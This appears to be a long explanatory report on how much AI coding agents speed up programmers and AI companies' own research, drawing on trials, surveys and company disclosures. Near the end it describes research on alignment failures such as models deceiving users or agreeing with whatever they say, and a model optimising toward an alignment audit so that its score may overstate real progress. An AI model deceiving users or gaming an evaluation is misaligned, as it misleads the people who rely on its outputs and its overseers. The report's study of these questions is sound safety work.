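The setting probably favoured working by hand. The programmers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, so they knew where to look for a fault. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, but couldn't entirely rule out an effect from the experiment itself. They warned against concluding that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't help in this one. The trial took place before the models of November 2025 came out, so the 19% figure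 is weak evidence about agents today. The programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, which is still a good reason to be careful with self-reports.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The programmers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) announced in February that the data had become unreliable, mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI.

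Some programmers refused to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

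Task times became harder to measure. Programmers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some ran several agents at once, so they couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken. Some also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one programmer finished none of those tasks.

If programmers withhold even a few tasks from a trial, the results can leave out most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All eleven would take 40 hours by hand and 21 with AI. If the programmer withholds the long task, the measured saving is only 5%.

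METR published its estimates anyway:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original programmers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. METR thinks these results probably understate the true speed-up, because the people and tasks missing from the trial are the ones AI was expected to help most. It concluded that AI was likely speeding up these programmers by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

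### Three times as fast, but not three times the value

Speed uplift is how much faster people do their tasks with AI, and value uplift is how much more their work is worth. People choose different tasks once they have AI, so even a perfect measure of speed uplift wouldn't be enough to determine value uplift.

Suppose a programmer spends ten hours a week on a sports club's software. Without AI, the programmer spends all ten on repairs the club needs. With an agent, the same repairs take eight hours. The programmer uses the other two to have the agent build a dashboard of court bookings, which would have taken 20 hours by hand. All of this work would have taken 30 hours by hand, so the programmer is three times as fast with the agent.

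But the dashboard is only a nice extra, worth about as much to the club as three hours of repairs by hand. The week's work is therefore worth 13 hours of repairs instead of ten, a 30% rise in value, even though speed has tripled. METR calls a job like this a "Cadillac task", one that people do only because AI has made it quick.

Value can lag behind speed even when every task is worth doing. METR (2026) gives an example in which AI makes pull requests five times faster to write but doesn't help with documents. For a ten-hour day, the numbers are:

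| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per document | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time per pull request | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Output in ten hours | 5 documents, 1 pull request | 5 documents, 5 pull requests |

The new output would take 30 hours by hand, so speed has again tripled. METR assumes that the value of the work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. Extra pull requests then add less and less value unless the number of documents grows too. Value rises from √5, or about 2.24, to √25, or 5, which is an uplift of 2.24 times. If the programmer stuck to the old mix of tasks, the same work would take six hours instead of ten, an uplift of only 1.67 times. In general,

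speed uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ speed uplift on new tasks

Measuring the benefit of AI on the old tasks understates it, because this leaves out the gain from switching to work that AI has made faster. Measurements on the new tasks overstate the benefit because they include work that nobody would have done by hand. This rule assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The 2025 trial suggests that they may not, in which case the old tasks can give an overestimate or the new tasks an underestimate.

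### What technical workers report

METR tried to measure uplift in both speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked about value in three ways, including how long people would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, also without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median speed uplift was 3 times. METR had expected speed uplift to be higher than value uplift, for the reasons above.

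People also thought the benefit was growing. On one of the value questions, the median retrospective estimate for March 2025 was 1.3 times, and the median for March 2026 was 2 times. The median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

The survey's figure of 1.3 for March 2025 is a reason to doubt its respondents' estimates. Participants in the 2025 trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their speed without AI. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so the trial doesn't prove its respondents wrong, but they may have made the same mistake.

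The sample may also favour people with strong views on AI. METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. About 70% of respondents were paid, $200 on average.

METR's own employees reported the lowest value uplift of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or the trial may have made them too pessimistic. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold uplift on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Similar problems affect AI companies' surveys of their own staff, such as Anthropic's.

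### Estimates from finished work

Researchers can estimate how much time AI saves by looking at what people produced with it and estimating how long that work would have taken by hand, rather than by asking people how much time they saved. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR compared this with the time each person spent working with Claude Code, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

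The time savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to about 13 times for another. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff became. In most of the 34 cases where people had made their own estimates, the language model's estimate was longer. Several staff members judged their own time savings over a few days, and all gave lower figures than this method did. The method may also undercount working time, since half an hour spent reading code without typing adds little or nothing to the count.

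Many of the tasks wouldn't have been done without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. The figures also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast over the whole day.

The person with the highest time savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Running agents in parallel may therefore add a lot to the time saved, and a trial that gives people one task at a time would miss this effect. But some of the extra tasks may not be worth much.

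Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It focused on 41 core contributors, and had three language models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then added up the hours for each day on which a person contributed:

| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|
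| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of work by hand in a normal working day, so the last column should mostly reflect help from AI. The 2% at the start comes from only two days out of 101. The rise from 1% in late 2025 to 8% is better evidence, and it came after the November 2025 models. But about 75% of the days in the latest quarter had less than 12 hours' worth of work, even though the people doing it build a coding agent and are probably unusually good at using one.

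The exact percentages are uncertain. For the typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. A change that took several days can also count towards a single day if its author saved it only at the end, but this could explain the rise only if saving habits changed. Epoch AI considers its estimates an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

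### Faster at first, more complex later

Code that an agent writes quickly can slow developers down later if it is hard to maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, the projects with Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months, this gain had disappeared.

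The code remained more complex. After adoption, a standard score for how hard code is to understand was 42% higher on average, and a program that scans for likely faults gave 30% more warnings. Much of this was because there was more code. After accounting for project size, complexity was about 9% higher.

He et al. found that complex code slowed later work, but complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel out the gain from Cursor. They think the gain probably also faded because many programmers became frustrated with Cursor and gave up. Their data support this, because the gain lasted in projects where people kept updating their Cursor settings. The fading average may therefore reflect how many people stopped using Cursor more than its effect on those who continued.

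A follow-up, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), studied agents that submit their own pull requests, which most of the projects adopted in spring and summer 2025. After adopting agents, projects with no sign of earlier AI tools made 36% more commits and added 77% more lines of code. Projects that already used an AI code editor showed no significant change in either. Complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%. But in the projects with earlier AI tools, it was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

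### Newer evidence from Microsoft and GitHub

Later agents seem to have had a more lasting effect. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using the command-line agents Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. Based on a comparison with engineers who used neither, they estimated that these early adopters merged 24% more pull requests from January to April than they would have without the agents, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but this difference could be due to chance.

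All the engineers already had GitHub Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the benefit of adding a command-line agent, not of AI as a whole. The engineers chose whether to use the agents, so early adopters may have differed from the rest. But when Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025, they found no effect, so the adopters weren't already improving faster than the others.

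In weeks when engineers used an agent on five or more days, they merged 50% more pull requests than in weeks when they didn't use one. This probably overstates the benefit, because engineers are likely to use agents that often in weeks when they have a lot of coding to do and few meetings or days off. Copilot CLI was associated with a bigger gain than Claude Code, 25% compared with 11%. That could be because engineers used them for different work, or because Copilot CLI suited Microsoft's systems better. Another reason for caution about this comparison is that Microsoft employs all three researchers and owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI.

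A merged pull request is still only a step towards software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone:

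| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks as the measure gets closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They also found that more new apps had been appearing overall across four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study largely misses software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of what AI researchers build.

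### How far the methods agree

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from their dates. To make the METR trials comparable with the rest, the table converts time saved into speed:

| Evidence | Period | People | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, trial | Early 2025 | 16 experienced open-source programmers | 0.84 times the speed |
| METR, second trial | From August 2025 | 10 of the same programmers; 47 others | 1.22 and 1.04 times the speed, probably too low |
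| METR, transcripts | January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 1.5 to 13 times the speed, an upper limit |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | January to April 2026 | Microsoft engineers | 1.24 times the merged pull requests |
| METR, survey | February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times the value, self-reported |

All the results from 2026 show a gain, and the programmers who took part in both METR trials appear to have gone from being slower with AI to being faster with it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 23 studies and finds a modest average productivity gain of 0.33 standard deviations. If productivity follows a bell curve, the average programmer with AI does better than about 63% of those without it. The effect varied a lot between settings.

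The measured gain depends mostly on what researchers count. Lines of code and the hours the work would have taken by hand give the largest figures. Merged pull requests, releases and self-reported value give gains of about 1.2 to 2 times. The lower end seems more credible for a typical experienced user in early 2026, because the upper end depends on people's own estimates. Gains could be much larger for people who run several agents well, who are also the most likely to have avoided METR's second trial.

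None of these studies shows whether a research team reaches useful results sooner when its members write code faster. The most recent data, from Epoch AI, end in June 2026, so they don't capture the effect of newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

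## How much of their own research do AI companies give to agents?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published measurements in 2026 of how much of their research they give to agents. Agents write most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once during their busiest moments. Agents handle a much smaller share of the work from request to finished result, between an eighth and a half depending on the company and what it counts.

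All these numbers come from companies that sell the agents they are measuring, which is hard to avoid because only they have the logs. A bigger problem is that the most striking figures measure inputs to research (lines of code, hours of running time or dollars), which can grow a lot without producing better models.

### Who writes the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's code base in May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the Claude Code preview in February 2025. Anthropic counts the merged lines that its records attribute to Claude. People wrote only some of the rest, because the records have gaps and other software generates some code automatically. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

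The share of code lines written by AI doesn't show who decided what the code should do or how much correction it needed. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote more than 75% of production code, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). But staff handed only 11.9% of pull requests entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. About 88% of changes still needed a person's edits, and a person checked every change before release.

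Both figures can be true because a small correction affects them so differently. If an agent writes 95 lines of a change and an engineer writes the other five, the change is 95% AI-written by lines, but it doesn't count as fully delegated. The five lines might fix a spelling mistake or stop the program from deleting a week of results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, concluded that some components of AI R&D were becoming automated while people remained involved.

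Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years with hardly any change. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers suggests the overstatement could be large, since AI tools increased the developers' lines of code far more than their releases.

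Code quality is harder to measure. Many people at Anthropic think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not everyone agrees. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic found that this automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website.

Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says it wouldn't have been done otherwise, so the four years shouldn't be counted as time saved, but users still got a more reliable service. However, Anthropic chose to describe this success, and METR (2026) warns that accounts of AI's contributions to research lean towards successes, which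 makes it hard to generalise from them.

### How long agents run, and what they cost

OpenAI's best-known figure, reported in September 2026, is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight hours that people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this total includes subagents and agents running at the same time. It doesn't mean that an agent did three days of a researcher's work in one day.

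Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) puts the October figure at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. That is the same as about two agents running day and night for each researcher. The August figure was on a different basis. If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, it comes to about 2.2 agent-workdays per calendar day, including weekends, so running time grew about two and a half times in two months.

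OpenAI also reports what its researchers' use of agents would cost a customer. The August figures in the table come from OpenAI's September report, and the others come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Date in 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | More than $600 | More than $7,000 |
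| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

These are the list prices OpenAI charges outside developers, not what it pays itself, so they mainly reflect how much text the agents process and which models they use. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its computers.

Running time, code volume and spending are only inputs, so they can be higher when an agent accomplishes less. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a new model is bad at arithmetic. On Monday an agent finds the cause in an hour, changes ten lines of code and uses $40 of tokens. On Tuesday the researcher asks about a similar fault, and the agent starts eight subagents, which run for ten hours each, write 4,000 lines of test code and use $3,000 of tokens without finding the answer.

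Running time and spending can also fall when a faster or cheaper model does the same job. Still, OpenAI's use of agents has grown fast, and the chips that run them could be running experiments instead, so the company evidently believes it gets something worthwhile in return. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track the capital share of their AI R&D spending, roughly the part spent on computing instead of people. This also measures an input, but it would show whether companies are shifting their research budgets from staff to computing.

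By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These figures are daily peaks and include subagents, so a single request split among 16 subagents can put a researcher in the top group.

Anthropic reports a total instead of a ratio. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. That would come to about 90,000 agent-workdays every 24 hours. To compare this with OpenAI's ratio, we would need to divide it by the number of people at Anthropic who do this work and know that both companies count idle or waiting agents the same way.

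OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. In January 2026 most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part. Token counts can't show who supplies the ideas, and they probably understate planning, since a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence and the code for it might take thousands of lines.

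Some of the better evidence that agents have replaced human work comes from OpenAI's support channels. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. This evidence covers only one kind of work, but it shows that people no longer needed a colleague's time, which can't be inferred from an increase in how long agents run.

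OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest in data going back to January 2025. An experiment is closer to a research result than a line of code is. But OpenAI's computing power grew a great deal over that period, so agents may account for only part of the increase, and the count doesn't show whether the extra experiments were worth running.

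### How often agents finish the job

Success rates are a better measure of delegation, because they count tasks that agents completed. From March to October 2026, OpenAI's agents went from completing 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help to completing 46%. On four- to eight-hour tasks they went from 13% to 35%. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI calls the result "jagged", because success varies so much with the kind of work:

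| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Coding agents do worst at writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. One plausible reason is that monitoring mostly requires an agent to notice a problem and report it, while serving code has to fit into a large system and run very efficiently. TechRadar gives a similar ranking for whole phases of research between August and October, with 69% success in communication, 58% in analysis and 43% in building research infrastructure.

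OpenAI's agents still needed help or failed about seven times in ten when working on training environments. This low rate of unaided success matters more than readers might guess from its place in the table, because this work contributes directly to the next generation of agents.

Overall success rates can change even if the agents stay the same. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of what people delegate and serving makes up the rest, the average is about 36%. If monitoring grows to three fifths, the average rises to about 57%. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may have come from such changes. Changes in the tasks could also have held the rates down, because people tend to delegate harder tasks as agents improve. Since OpenAI's rates rose by more than 20 points for both task lengths while new models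 were coming out, better agents seem likely to explain much of the rise.

For OpenAI's September report, which covered January to July, an AI system judged whether agents had succeeded at their tasks. OpenAI excluded tasks from the success rates when the system could not establish their real outcome. If agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 40 and leave 20 in doubt, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

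In the same report, OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require a particular success rate or limit the amount of direction. In the six months before the report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The claim is believable if it means that the system sometimes completes such tasks with help. It doesn't mean that OpenAI can leave an agent alone with a three-day task and expect a result. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

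Anthropic's comparable figure looks much higher. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions run by Anthropic's staff, up 50 percentage points in six months. In these sessions, the problem has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

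Another copy of Claude counted a session as successful if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. This misses mistakes found after the session ended, and a model may be too lenient with work that resembles its own. A different standard can change the result a great deal. In Anthropic's study of ordinary Claude Code sessions, which required firm evidence of success, even expert users succeeded only about a third of the time. Anthropic's staff may well get more out of Claude than its customers do, but much of the difference in success rates probably comes from how the studies defined success.

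Anthropic groups sessions by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI groups tasks by length. A twenty-minute problem can be more open-ended than one that takes all day, so the figures of 76% at Anthropic and 46% at OpenAI don't show that Anthropic's agents are better.

One of Anthropic's tests gives every new model the same task, so the results can be compared over time. The model must make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The results do show that Claude got much better at one kind of research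 work, where someone else sets the goal and a program can measure the result.

### A quarter of the work at level 4

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, comes closest to a direct answer. It rates the company's research and development tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 and reports the share of work at each level. According to Raj, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means level 4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached level 5, where the AI works without people.

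The 90% includes the 26%, so about two thirds of the work was at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions. This is consistent with the figures for code, since Claude can write four fifths of the merged lines while people still closely direct most of the work.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports the same figure as the share of R&D that Claude "drives". "Drives" is too strong, because a person still sets the goal at level 4. Google DeepMind's 11.9% is stricter because it counts only pull requests that staff handed over completely to agents. The gap between the two companies may therefore come mostly from what they count.

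Daily work may also have changed less than the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. If agents were already close to level 4 on many tasks in February, a moderate improvement could have moved a quarter of the work to level 4. An agent could also get much better at a task that stays at level 3, and the 26% wouldn't change. A company that wanted to show steady progress could publish the full distribution across levels every month.

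The index depends on how much weight each task gets, and there is no agreed rule for setting those weights. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work can introduce errors. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. This could help a good deal, because they could check a sample of tasks rated at level 4 to see how much a person had done.

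Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less detail than OpenAI, whose reports break success down by month and by length of task. Google DeepMind published a similar breakdown in October, though for only one period. The criticism seems right. An index helps researchers follow one company over time, but other researchers can do more with success rates, which can be compared with benchmarks and with each other.

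Anthropic also found that about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D went to safety work in one week of July 2026. The share was higher, about 12%, for research that AI carried out. Some safety research needs a lot of human thought and little computing, so the 6% probably understates the company's total effort on safety.

### What employees say agents are worth

None of these measures shows how much more the staff achieve with AI, so the companies also asked them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

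The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should keep the figure conservative. If the answers are accurate, four times is therefore a very large gain. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought hard about the question and METR's trial showed how easily programmers overestimate AI's help. It still finds the overall claim plausible.

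Redwood Research's best guess, made with low confidence, is that AI had the same effect as making Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also believes that employees who have thought carefully about the question would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. This is one outsider's estimate, and it disagrees with the impressions of 130 insiders, but it is closer to the other evidence. Technical workers in METR's survey from the same months reported median gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times.

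OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of their team's computing power.

The first answer gives a rough estimate of uplift. If a team would be equally happy with 60 people who have agents or 100 people who don't, each person with agents does the work of about 1.67 people without them (100/60). This is much closer to Redwood's guess than to Anthropic's median. The estimate may be too low if people imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none, because it would then leave out what the older agents contribute. It may be too high if people found it easy to give up colleagues for only three months, since some of the harm from losing them, such as lost expertise, would show up later. People also knew the question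 was hypothetical.

The second answer suggests that researchers value computing power highly, since they would give up less of it than of their staff to keep the same agents. If AI companies are already short of computing power for experiments, faster coding may help research less than these surveys imply.

In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer who used a model from 2024, Infobae reports. The sample is small, and the poll compared two kinds of help for a researcher, so it doesn't show that the model could do the engineer's whole job. Many people could also prefer an agent because it answers at once and at any hour, even if the engineer's work were better.

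Staff surveys have already caused one dispute about safety. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating research and development. It relied partly on an internal survey of how staff used the model, separate from the March poll. METR reviewed the argument and said in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

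METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was a problem. METR also knew from its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a small error that matters more when there are few answers. METR recommended a bigger sample, different framing and finer answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

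METR's more important objection was to the reasoning: Anthropic had argued about whether its model could automate R&D but overlooked the possibility that AI substantially speeds up AI research well before it can do all of it. A company could therefore correctly show that no model can replace its researchers and still miss a large change in the pace of its work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. METR published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

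The complaint about sample size seems to apply to Google DeepMind as well. In October 2026 it concluded, based on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. The respondents are well placed to judge whether projects finish sooner, but they may know less than the engineers who use agents all day about how much of the work agents do.

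## Can agents decide what research to do?

When someone else has set the goal and a program can score the result, the best agents now choose experiments at least as well as experienced researchers. There is much less evidence that agents can tell which goals are worth pursuing, and OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind the company's newest models.

AI researchers often call this kind of judgement "research taste". *TastyBench*, a December 2025 attempt to measure it, separates strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). A team thinking about making its model better at arithmetic needs strategic taste to decide whether arithmetic is worth a month of computing time, and tactical taste to decide which mix of training text to try first.

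### When the goal and the score are fixed

In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude's speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year. People set the goal in this test, and Claude makes only small tactical choices. A bad idea does little harm because Claude measures how fast each version runs before it chooses the next one.

Agents gained far less on code that people had already optimised. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun contest had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and the best agent in METR's trial gained only about 1.5% on top of that. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the contest's maintainer thought that the project could use about 70% of the agents' ideas but that many weren't very original. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.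 Choosing which ideas to try matters more once the obvious improvements are gone, so the 52-fold speedup is weak evidence about how agents would do on code that experts have spent years improving.

### When agents choose the method

In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. Each method was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 65% closes a quarter of the gap.

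Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents had about ten times as long. The comparison shows that the agents could keep making progress on a research problem without anyone telling them what to try next, but not that they choose better experiments hour for hour.

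The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the agents may have partly found what suited the small models in the test. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covered ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they say. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. It then saw its own score and the other agents' scores before proposing its next method. The agents could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of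 a stronger model.

The agents' methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

The human ideas came from 28 safety researchers, who had each published on at least one of the failures and spent up to eight hours on a proposal. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, enough that some will score well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either.

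In a fairer test of whether agents need human direction, they started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so a human starting point added little on these problems. But all the agents had read the same survey of earlier research, and those given a human idea could drop it after a fair try, so the two kinds of run may not have differed much in practice.

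The agents chose conventional methods. Of their methods for addressing the tendency to agree with users, 98% followed the same published approach. When Chen and colleagues rejected methods that weren't novel enough, the agents found more original ones. In simulated conversations, these did much better on one failure and worse on another.

Another trial came closer to real AI development. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to choose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was trying to score well on that audit, so the scores probably overstate how close its data came to Anthropic's full training.

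### Choosing the next experiment

An agent may do well in these studies because it has good ideas or because it can code and test ordinary ideas quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the quality of ideas from the ability to carry them out. The tested model could only describe experiments in words. A second agent, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Human experts worked under the same conditions.

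The eight tasks included selecting training text and making models resist hostile requests. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt at each task. If that expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

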